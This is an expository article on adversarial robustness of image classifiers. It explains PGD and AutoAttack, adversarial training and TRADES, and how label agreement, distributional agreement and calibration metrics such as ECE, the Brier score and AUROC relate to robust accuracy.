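# Agreement Between Clean and Adversarially Perturbed Inputs, and What Calibration Says About Adversarial Robustness

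## What do robustness, agreement and calibration mean for a classifier?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small changes to its inputs to mislead it. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where changes too faint for people to see can make an otherwise accurate neural network misclassify a picture. People who build robust classifiers often also want agreement (or consistency), which means that the output stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly, and calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Whether either property is part of robustness, or a sign of it, depends on how the terms are defined.

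### From an image to a set of probabilities

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. With $K$ classes and scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Scores of 3, 1 and 0, for instance, give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The full set of probabilities is the output distribution. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls the model's confidence. Multiplying all three scores by ten leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the confidence from 84% to almost 100%. So a model's decisions and its confidence can change separately.

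### Adversarial examples and how to look for them

A clean input is an image as it comes from the data. When the model classifies that image correctly, a slightly altered version that it gets wrong is called an adversarial example. The altered image must lie within a distance $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget, of the original. The most common measure of distance is the infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, so each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 255) may change by at most eight steps. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses that budget for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Researchers choose these budgets so that no permitted change should alter the true label, because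 a changed prediction would not be a mistake if the true label had changed with it.

Standard accuracy is the share of clean test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute that exactly for a network of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack will make a model look more robust than it is.

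The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made central to both testing and training. PGD starts from a random point within the budget around the clean image. It then computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls back any pixel that has strayed outside the budget, and repeats these steps. The loss is normally cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class $y$. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step from the clean image, as large as the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.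 They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When the probability of the true class is very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Extreme confidence can therefore make the attack fail even when the model is still vulnerable. Croce and Hein's alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack,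 searches at random and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.7% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.2% against all four. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 models from published defences, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and the field now uses it that way.

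### Training against the attack

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true label, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum picks, for each image, the permitted change that hurts the model most. The outer minimum then asks for parameters that make the average of those worst losses as small as possible. In practice PGD supplies an approximate answer to the inner problem, and the training algorithm takes an ordinary step on the perturbed images in place of the clean ones.

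On CIFAR-10 this gave a network with 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 95.2% on clean images, so the gain in robustness came with a 7.9-point loss in clean accuracy. The objective compares the output on the perturbed image only with the true label. It has no term for matching that output to the one on the clean image (TRADES, a later loss, adds one) and no term for making the confidence accurate.

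### Two kinds of agreement

"The output stays the same" can mean two things. Label agreement holds when the predicted class is the same on the clean and the perturbed input. Distributional agreement holds when all the class probabilities are nearly the same.

Label agreement compares the model's answer on the perturbed image with its own answer on the clean image, while robust accuracy compares it with the clean image's true label. The two are easy to confuse, and the literature has not always distinguished them. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions of a successful attack, which compare the model's answer on the perturbed image with its answer on the clean image, the true label of the clean image, or the true label of the perturbed image. They preferred the last because only that comparison guarantees a real mistake, but *Statistically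 Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that perturbed images usually have no labels.

An image counts towards robust accuracy exactly when the model classifies the clean version correctly and keeps that label under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed standard accuracy, and the gap between them is the share of images that the model classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies under some allowed perturbation. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the gap was 41.5 percentage points. If the model wrongly labels an image a frog before and after every attack, the labels agree perfectly, but the image adds nothing to robust accuracy.

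Distributional agreement is usually stricter than label agreement. If the probabilities go from 90% cat and 10% dog to 55% cat and 45% dog, the label stays the same even though the distribution has changed a lot. But near the boundary between two classes, a small change in the distribution can flip the label, as when the probabilities shift from 51% cat and 49% dog to 49% cat and 51% dog. Whether two distributions count as "nearly the same" depends on how the distance between them is measured, and several measures are possible.

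### Calibration, and why none of these properties implies the others

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct. Guo and colleagues give the example that of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. Formally, $P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p$ for every $p$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true class and $\hat p$ the confidence. Calibration is defined over a population of inputs, not for a single input. A model may be calibrated on clean photographs and badly miscalibrated on perturbed ones, so a claim of calibration means little without knowing which inputs it covers.

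Consider a model that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, it gives every class 10% on every image, and a fixed rule for ties makes it answer "aeroplane" each time. No attack can change its output, so it has perfect agreement of both kinds. It is also perfectly calibrated, because its confidence is 10% and it is right on one image in ten. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* shows that such a predictor meets even a stronger definition of calibration, which covers the whole output distribution and not only the top class. All inputs receive the same prediction, so the group of inputs with that prediction is the entire population, and its class frequencies equal the prediction. Yet the model is useless as a classifier, since its standard and robust accuracy are both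 10%.

Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD learned to predict the same class for every image, although the same networks could learn a working classifier from clean data. Calibration scores do not penalise this behaviour either. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), always predicting the base rate gets an error at least as low as predicting the true probabilities, on every calibration measure known before that paper. In a finite sample, a predictor that outputs many different values has few outcomes for each, so chance alone produces some apparent error, whereas a constant predictor pools all the outcomes under one value. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) discusses ways to "cheat" calibration and concludes that it cannot be the only goal of training.

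A model can also have perfect agreement but poor calibration. If it answers "aeroplane" with 99% confidence on every image, its prediction never changes, but its confidence is 89 points above its accuracy. An ordinary network can be calibrated without becoming robust by temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number fitted on held-out data. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most data sets. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class of any input, clean or perturbed, so label agreement and both accuracies stay the same. An ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under the one-step attack, and temperature scaling would not have changed either figure.

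Rescaling can also produce distributional agreement without improving robustness. Dividing the scores by a very large number brings every output close to an even spread over the classes. The clean and perturbed distributions become almost identical, but the attacks flip exactly as many labels as before. Agreement or calibration is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless accuracy accompanies it.

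### The other meaning of "calibration" and "consistency"

Readers who search for these words in learning theory will find them attached to a different question. Robust error is a count of mistakes, which gradient methods cannot minimise directly, so training minimises a substitute such as cross-entropy. Theorists call a substitute loss consistent if driving it to its minimum always drives the true error to its minimum as well; calibration is a closely related condition that they check one input at a time. (Usage varies: Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, mention that their "consistency" often goes by "calibration" outside the adversarial setting.)

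Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, concluded that commonly used losses carry no such guarantee. Frank and Niles-Weed gave the exact condition for two classes. If $\phi(\alpha)$ is the loss when the score favours the true class by $\alpha$, the guarantee holds for all data distributions if and only if the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ falls below $\phi(0)$ for some $\alpha$. No convex loss, including cross-entropy, meets this condition. Their counterexample is peculiar, however, because the two classes overlap completely and the budget is large enough to move any point onto any other. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, showed that for smoothly distributed data a convex loss fails only when the best possible robust classifier is not, in a technical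 sense, unique. If the classes are two bell curves of equal width, a convex loss does not fail as long as the budget is less than half the distance between their centres. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, describes the failures as "rather atypical".

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model with perfect robust accuracy can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one with almost none. Suppose there are two classes and that, under the worst attack, model A gives the true class 50.1% on every image. It is right every time, and its loss is about 0.691. Model B gives the true class 49.9% on 99 images out of 100 and nearly 100% on the last. It is wrong 99 times, but its average loss is about 0.688. A lower adversarial loss therefore does not prove higher robust accuracy, which is one reason to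 report the accuracy itself. Below, "calibration" refers only to the match between confidence and accuracy, and "agreement" replaces "consistency" for outputs that stay the same.

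## How are agreement and calibration measured?

Researchers can measure agreement on unlabelled images, but they need labels to measure calibration.

### Distances between two outputs

The label flip rate is the share of test images whose predicted class differs between the clean and perturbed versions. Every prediction that goes from right to wrong also changes class, so the flip rate is at least as large as the drop in accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost 41.5 percentage points of accuracy under PGD, so at least 41.5% of its predicted labels flipped. Predictions that move from one wrong class to another add to the flip rate without changing the accuracy.

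Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, measure label agreement one image at a time. They search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class and use its size as the measure of that image's robustness. This size is an upper bound on the true minimum, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation.

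Distributional agreement needs a distance between two sets of probabilities. Let $p$ be the output on the clean image and $q$ the output on the perturbed one. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives it as the divergence that corresponds to log-loss, another name for cross-entropy: if labels really followed $p$, the KL divergence would be the average extra loss from predicting $q$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result. The divergence also grows without limit as $q_k$ approaches zero for a class that has substantial probability under $p$.

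The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both difficulties by comparing each output with their midpoint, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 with natural logarithms. Squared error, $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, is simpler and never exceeds 2.

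The table applies these measures to two changes in a three-class output.

| Measure | (0.51, 0.49, 0) becomes (0.49, 0.51, 0) | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) becomes (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Label flips | yes | no |
| KL divergence | 0.0008 | 0.13 |
| JS divergence | 0.0002 | 0.033 |
| Squared error | 0.0008 | 0.105 |

All three distances are more than a hundred times larger for the change that keeps the label. So we can't tell from the average KL divergence over a test set how many labels flipped, or from the flip rate how far the probabilities moved.

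A label flip does, however, require a minimum KL divergence. If the top class in the clean output leads every other class by at least $g$, a flip must change the probabilities of the two classes involved by at least $g$ in total, so the KL divergence must be at least $g^2/2$ by Pinsker's inequality. For example, the top class in (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) leads by 0.5, so a flip needs a divergence of at least 0.125. The change in the table has a slightly larger divergence but doesn't change the label, so reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee a flip.

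### Why the attack matters

Measured agreement depends on the attack used. The usual attacks raise the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the true class, and the perturbation that raises the loss most may not be the one that changes the output most. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 60%. An attack on the loss might lower that to 40%, for a KL divergence of 0.08. Another perturbation within the budget might raise it to 95%, for a divergence of 0.56, but an attack on the loss would steer away from it because it lowers the loss. To find the largest change in the output, an attacker has to maximise the divergence itself. That search must start slightly away from the clean image, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero.

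Calibration figures also depend on the attack. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) ran four attacks that raised or lowered the model's loss, measured against either the true class or the predicted one. The attacks never changed the predicted class, so the flip rate was zero by construction. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the calibration error was 3.1% on clean images and ranged from 2.5% to 18.8% under attacks with a budget of 8/255. A figure for agreement or calibration under attack means little unless it is reported with both the attack's objective and its budget.

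### Expected calibration error

The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The definition of calibration refers to the accuracy at each exact level of confidence, but a test set rarely contains two predictions with exactly the same confidence. Guo and colleagues therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into 15 bins of equal width and sort the predictions into them. If bin $m$ holds a share $w_m$ of the predictions, with accuracy $a_m$ and mean confidence $c_m$, then

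$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} w_m\, |a_m - c_m|.$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 predictions, a model makes 60 with confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.8. It makes the other 40 with confidence 0.6 and gets 28 right, an accuracy of 0.7. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in each group, so the ECE is 0.10. But over all 100 predictions, the mean confidence is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.76, a gap of only 0.02, because the model's overconfidence on the 60 nearly cancels its underconfidence on the 40.

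*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the calibration error into overconfidence and underconfidence. For the 100 predictions, overconfidence contributes 0.06 and underconfidence 0.04. Their sum, 0.10, is the ECE, and their difference, 0.02, is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

"Overconfidence" has another meaning in some of the robustness literature. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, define it as the mean confidence on wrong predictions, and underconfidence as one minus the mean confidence on right predictions. By these definitions, the model above has an overconfidence of 0.75 and an underconfidence of 0.21. A perfectly calibrated model that makes any mistakes scores above zero on both, so lower "overconfidence" in this sense doesn't imply better calibration.

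### Two bounds on ECE

Two averages, the overall accuracy $a$ and the mean confidence $c$, already confine the ECE to a range. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m w_m |a_m - c_m| \;\ge\; \Big|\sum_m w_m (a_m - c_m)\Big| = |a - c|.$$

For the upper bound, note that neither accuracy nor confidence can exceed 1. In each bin,

$$|a_m - c_m| = |(1-c_m) - (1-a_m)| \le (1-a_m) + (1-c_m),$$

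and averaging over the bins gives $\mathrm{ECE} \le (1-a) + (1-c)$. For the 100 predictions the bounds are 0.02 and 0.46, with the true figure of 0.10 in between. Both bounds hold for any choice of bins. Grabinski and colleagues quote an inequality between ECE and their own two quantities, which turns out to be the lower bound in another form once the terms are multiplied out.

The lower bound is exact when the model is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin. In the overconfident case, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. The bound shows how strongly ECE under attack depends on robust accuracy. A model with 45% accuracy and 60% mean confidence under attack has an ECE of at least 0.15, regardless of how the bins are chosen.

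The upper bound matters for easy data sets. A model with 98% accuracy and 99% mean confidence can't have an ECE above 3%, even if its confidence is unrelated to which answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues saw a similar effect in a network trained on photographs of house numbers, which had an ECE of only 0.44%, while most of their networks had between 4% and 10%. They point out that the network's error rate was also low, at 1.98%, so its ratio of ECE to error was about the same as for the other networks.

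### The Brier score

The Brier score measures accuracy and calibration together. For one image with true class $y$ it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\mathbf{1}\{y=k\} - p_k\big)^2,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y=k\}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. *Calibration in Context* (2026) describes it as a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only the true class probabilities give the lowest expected score. Robustness papers also use a top-label version: Emde and colleagues take the squared difference between the confidence and 1 if the prediction is right, or 0 if it is wrong.

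*Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives the split into calibration and refinement. If the predictions take a limited number of distinct values, and $w_m$, $a_m$ and $c_m$ now refer to the group of predictions with value $c_m$, the top-label score is

$$\underbrace{\sum_m w_m (a_m - c_m)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_m w_m\, a_m(1-a_m)}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

The calibration term is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The refinement term is small when each group of predictions is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so that confidence separates good answers from bad ones. For the 100 predictions, the score is 0.19, with 0.01 from calibration and 0.18 from refinement, so perfect recalibration would only lower it to 0.18.

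The top-label Brier score can be misleading under attack. The model from the previous section that gives all ten classes 10% on every image has a top-label score of only 0.09, better than the 0.19 of a model that is right 76% of the time. The ten-percent model is usually wrong, but its confidence is so low that each error adds little to its score. The full Brier score avoids this problem. It is 0.90 for the ten-percent model and at most 0.50 for the other one, however that model spreads its remaining probability.

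### What is wrong with ECE

The choice of bins can change the ECE. With two bins instead of 15, the predictions at 0.9 and 0.6 fall into the same bin, their errors cancel, and the ECE drops from 0.10 to 0.02. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) describe this cancellation in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. They also note that networks are usually so confident that one or two equal-width bins hold most of the predictions and largely determine the ECE. They recommend equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, equal-count bins made the ranking of recalibration methods more stable when the number of bins varied.

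Nixon and colleagues also object that ECE measures calibration only for the predicted class. On ImageNet, one recalibration method reduced ordinary ECE to 0.015, while a version computed separately for each class was 0.18. A doctor may also care about the second most likely disease, and ordinary ECE doesn't measure whether its probability is well calibrated.

Chance also adds error. If a bin holds 25 predictions and the model's real accuracy there is 80%, the observed accuracy will typically be about six points too high or too low. Because ECE uses the absolute value of the gap, errors in both directions count as miscalibration. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the confidence levels of a real CIFAR-10 network. On samples of 200, the 15-bin ECE was systematically large, even though the model's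 true calibration error was zero. They found that this bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models and that equal-count bins reduced it.

A deeper fault is that ECE is discontinuous. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give an example with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always 1. A model that gives label 1 a probability of exactly 0.5 on both inputs is perfectly calibrated. If the prediction falls by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ on the input labelled 0 and rises by the same amount on the other, each predicted value has a certain outcome, so the ECE jumps from 0 to $0.5 - \epsilon$. The binned ECE also depends on whether the number of equal-width bins is even or odd. An even number puts a boundary at 0.5 and gives $0.5 - \epsilon$, while an odd number puts both predictions in the middle bin and gives 0. *A Unifying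 Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proves the discontinuity in general terms.

This matters for agreement because two outputs can be almost identical on every image and still have very different ECEs. Smooth calibration error, an alternative that Gopalan and Hu discuss, changes only slightly when the predictions change slightly. Two-class ECE equals the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[w(p)(y-p)]$ over all weighting functions $w$ with values between −1 and 1, where $p$ is the predicted probability of label 1. The smooth version allows only functions $w$ that change no faster than $p$ does, so it can differ between two predictors by at most twice the average difference between their predictions. If perturbing the images changes a model's probabilities by 0.01 on average and leaves the labels unchanged, the smooth calibration error changes by at most 0.02.

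It is less clear how often the discontinuity causes trouble in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) compared binned ECE with a continuous version, made by smoothing the logits, on pretrained image classifiers. The two tracked each other closely, which suggests that the two-input example is not typical of real networks, though these were initial experiments.

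For work on attacks, the most serious weakness of ECE may be that, as Grabinski and colleagues warn, it is hard to interpret when a model is right less than half the time. At zero accuracy, ECE is just the mean confidence, so a model can lower it by being less confident in every prediction. Suppose instead that a ten-class model under attack is right on 10 images in 100, with a confidence of 14% on its right answers and 15% on its wrong ones. With 15 equal-width bins, its ECE is about 0.05, which would be respectable on clean images, even though the model is more confident when it is wrong. Strong attacks often push accuracy below 50%, even for robust models, so a low ECE under attack should be read alongside the accuracy.

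### Better estimators

No estimator of calibration error can be accurate for every data distribution. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state this limit for two classes and a squared version of ECE. If a model's outputs cover some interval around 0.5, for any estimator and sample size there are distributions on which the estimator's average result is off by about 0.125. Every method must assume that calibration error doesn't vary sharply between neighbouring confidence levels.

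Their own estimator, rankECE, sorts the predictions by predicted probability instead of binning them. It subtracts each prediction from its label, multiplies the differences for each neighbouring pair, and averages the products. Neighbours have nearly the same predicted probability, so if the model overestimates at that level, both differences tend to be negative and their product positive. For a calibrated model, the products average to zero. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model.

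V-ECE, the method of Berta and colleagues, uses the fact that calibration error equals the amount by which the best possible recalibration would lower a suitable loss. The method fits a recalibration function on part of the data and measures the improvement on the rest. An imperfect function lowers the loss by less than the best one would, so the estimate is, on average, a lower bound on the calibration error. On a benchmark of several hundred classifiers whose true error was known by construction, V-ECE was the most accurate of five multiclass estimators. It overestimated the error in 5% to 10% of trials, compared with 99% for the main existing alternative.

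With two classes, V-ECE's advantage mostly disappeared. For the ordinary absolute error, ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the default version of V-ECE. Whether a model's top prediction is right is also a two-way question, so equal-count bins look like a reasonable choice for measuring confidence calibration. But the benchmark used tabular data, with no images and no attacks, and many of its two-class models were well calibrated from the start.

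### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number called the temperature, $T$. A value above 1 lowers the confidence and a value below 1 raises it. With $T=2$, the confidence for the logits 3, 1 and 0 falls from 84% to 63%. Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that minimises the cross-entropy on the held-out data. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one CIFAR-100 network and from 5.5% to 1.9% for an ImageNet network.

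Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this fitting problem is convex in $1/T$, which makes it easy to solve. The problem has a single solution as long as the model misclassifies at least one held-out example. If the model makes no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and fitting pushes the model's confidence towards 100%. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class.

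A single temperature cannot correct every calibration error. In the example of the 100 predictions, the 0.9 confidences should be lower and the 0.6 confidences higher, but changing the temperature moves both in the same direction. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out data come from the same distribution as the test data, so a temperature fitted on clean images is not guaranteed to calibrate the model on attacked ones.

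### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Someone who wants to reject doubtful predictions may care less about calibration than about whether wrong predictions have lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right predictions above each confidence threshold against the share of wrong ones. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Grabinski and colleagues use such curves to test whether robust models' errors can be detected from their confidence.

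The AUROC for the 100 predictions is 0.57. Correcting the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 and from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the ECE to zero but doesn't change the AUROC, because the predictions stay in the same order. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but its confidence still barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, a model that gives a confidence of 0.6 to each of 76 right answers and 0.5 to each of 24 wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, although its ECE is 0.42.

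Temperature scaling can change the order of a model's confidences across inputs when there are three or more classes, but never when there are two. For example, the output (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) has a higher confidence than (0.45, 0.275, 0.275), but its runner-up is much closer. At a temperature of 0.25, the confidences become 0.52 and 0.78, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling can therefore alter how well a model's errors can be detected from its confidence.

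## Why train a classifier to give the same output on clean and perturbed inputs?

A photograph of a fox still shows a fox after every pixel value shifts by a few steps out of 255, so a classifier that labels the original correctly should give the altered copy the same label. This reasoning holds only if the perturbation budget is too small to change the true label. Under that condition, a classifier that is always right, attacked or not, must also have perfect label agreement. Perfect agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however, because a classifier that always answers "aeroplane" has perfect agreement but mislabels every image of anything else.

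The argument concerns only the predicted class, and researchers disagree about whether the other probabilities need to match as well. Most training methods nevertheless penalise changes in the whole output, partly because the predicted class changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training.

### Splitting robust error into two parts

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) gave the argument a mathematical form in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They considered two classes, labelled $-1$ and $+1$, and a model that computes one score $f(x)$ and predicts the class with the same sign. The clean error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the probability that the model is wrong about a clean image $X$ with label $Y$, meaning that $f(X)Y \le 0$. The robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the probability that $f(X')Y \le 0$ for at least one $X'$ within the budget of $X$.

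Take any image that adds to the robust error. If the model is wrong about the clean version, the image also adds to the clean error. If the model is right about the clean version, then $f(X)$ has the correct sign and some $f(X')$ doesn't. The score must change sign somewhere between the two, so the image lies within the budget of the decision boundary, where $f$ is zero. No image can be in both situations, so the probabilities add up:

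$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that a perturbation within the budget can move across the decision boundary. It equals standard accuracy minus robust accuracy, which was 41.5 percentage points under PGD for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

An image lies close to the boundary when $f(X)f(X') \le 0$ for some permitted $X'$, which doesn't depend on the label. The boundary error depends on the label only because it counts such an image only if the clean answer is right. Zhang and colleagues dropped that requirement, which cannot make the total smaller. They then replaced the yes-or-no condition with a smooth loss that is at least 1 whenever the two scores differ in sign. The result is an upper bound on the boundary error that gradient descent can reduce without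 any labels. The bound also penalises changes to wrong answers, although keeping a wrong answer fixed doesn't improve robust accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues proved that no bound of this form could be tighter for every data distribution. This worst-case result doesn't show that the bound is close for real images. In their test on handwritten ones and threes, the bound exceeded the robust error by 0.006 to 0.007. The robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice as large.

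They also gave an example in which robustness and accuracy conflict. The interval from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no clean error, but every point is within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has a clean error and a robust error of 50%, so it is less accurate but more robust. In this example, however, a permitted change can move a point into a region with a different true label, so the premise of the argument for agreement is false and a good classifier should change its answer.

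### The TRADES loss

The training method that Zhang and colleagues derived from the decomposition is called TRADES. For any number of classes, its loss on an image $x$ with label $y$ is usually written as

$$-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the output distribution. The cross-entropy on the clean image stands in for the clean error, and the KL divergence stands in for the boundary error. Unlike adversarial training, TRADES compares the attacked output with the clean one, and it uses the label only for the clean image. The KL term therefore needs no label, and unlabelled images can help to estimate it.

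The number $\beta$ sets the weight on disagreement between the clean and perturbed outputs. Suppose the true class has a probability of 70% on the clean image, and the worst perturbation changes the output from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.45, 0.40, 0.15). The cross-entropy is 0.36 and the divergence is 0.13. With $\beta = 1$, the total loss is 0.49, most of it from the cross-entropy. With $\beta = 6$, a common choice, the total is 1.14, and the weighted divergence contributes more than twice as much as the cross-entropy, even though the predicted class hasn't changed. At $\beta = 0$, the method is ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows without limit, any change in the output outweighs any number of classification mistakes, and a constant output becomes the best solution.

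A label flip requires a minimum KL divergence, so the labels are guaranteed to agree if the largest divergence within the perturbation budget stays below that minimum. Training relies on an attack to find the largest divergence, so it can only estimate it. TRADES starts the attack from a slightly noisy copy of the clean image and takes several PGD steps to increase the divergence (ten in the CIFAR-10 experiments) before updating the model.

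The original paper wrote $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$ and used the cross-entropy between the two outputs, whereas later work such as *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the penalty as the KL divergence. The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean output, which measures how evenly that output spreads its probability. The attack is the same in both versions because the clean output stays fixed while the attack runs. But training on the cross-entropy version also rewards the model for concentrating its probability on fewer classes, so the two versions may lead to different confidence.

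On CIFAR-10, TRADES with $\beta = 6$ reached 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, against 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, though its clean accuracy was lower. The advantage was smaller in a fairer comparison. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same kind of network with TRADES and with Mądry's adversarial training, kept the best version from each run and attacked it with AutoAttack. TRADES reached 53.0% accuracy and adversarial training 51.2%.

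### Pairing outputs before TRADES

Before TRADES, researchers had already trained classifiers to give similar outputs on clean and altered images, in some cases to cope with ordinary image damage such as compression. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two neighbouring video frames that people couldn't tell apart. A leading network gave "fox" a score of 27% on one and 63% on the other. Stability training adds random noise to every pixel in a copy of each image and penalises the difference between the network's outputs on the original and the copy.

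Stability training keeps noisy copies of images out of the classification loss, because training on such copies directly had made a network worse at the related task of ranking images by similarity. On ImageNet, stability training raised accuracy on heavily compressed images from 61.1% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the originals barely changed.

Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations, because an image has thousands of pixels and a random direction rarely resembles the one that hurts the model most. When Zhang and colleagues applied stability training, which uses random noise, to CIFAR-10, the network had 94.6% accuracy on clean images and 0.15% under a PGD attack.

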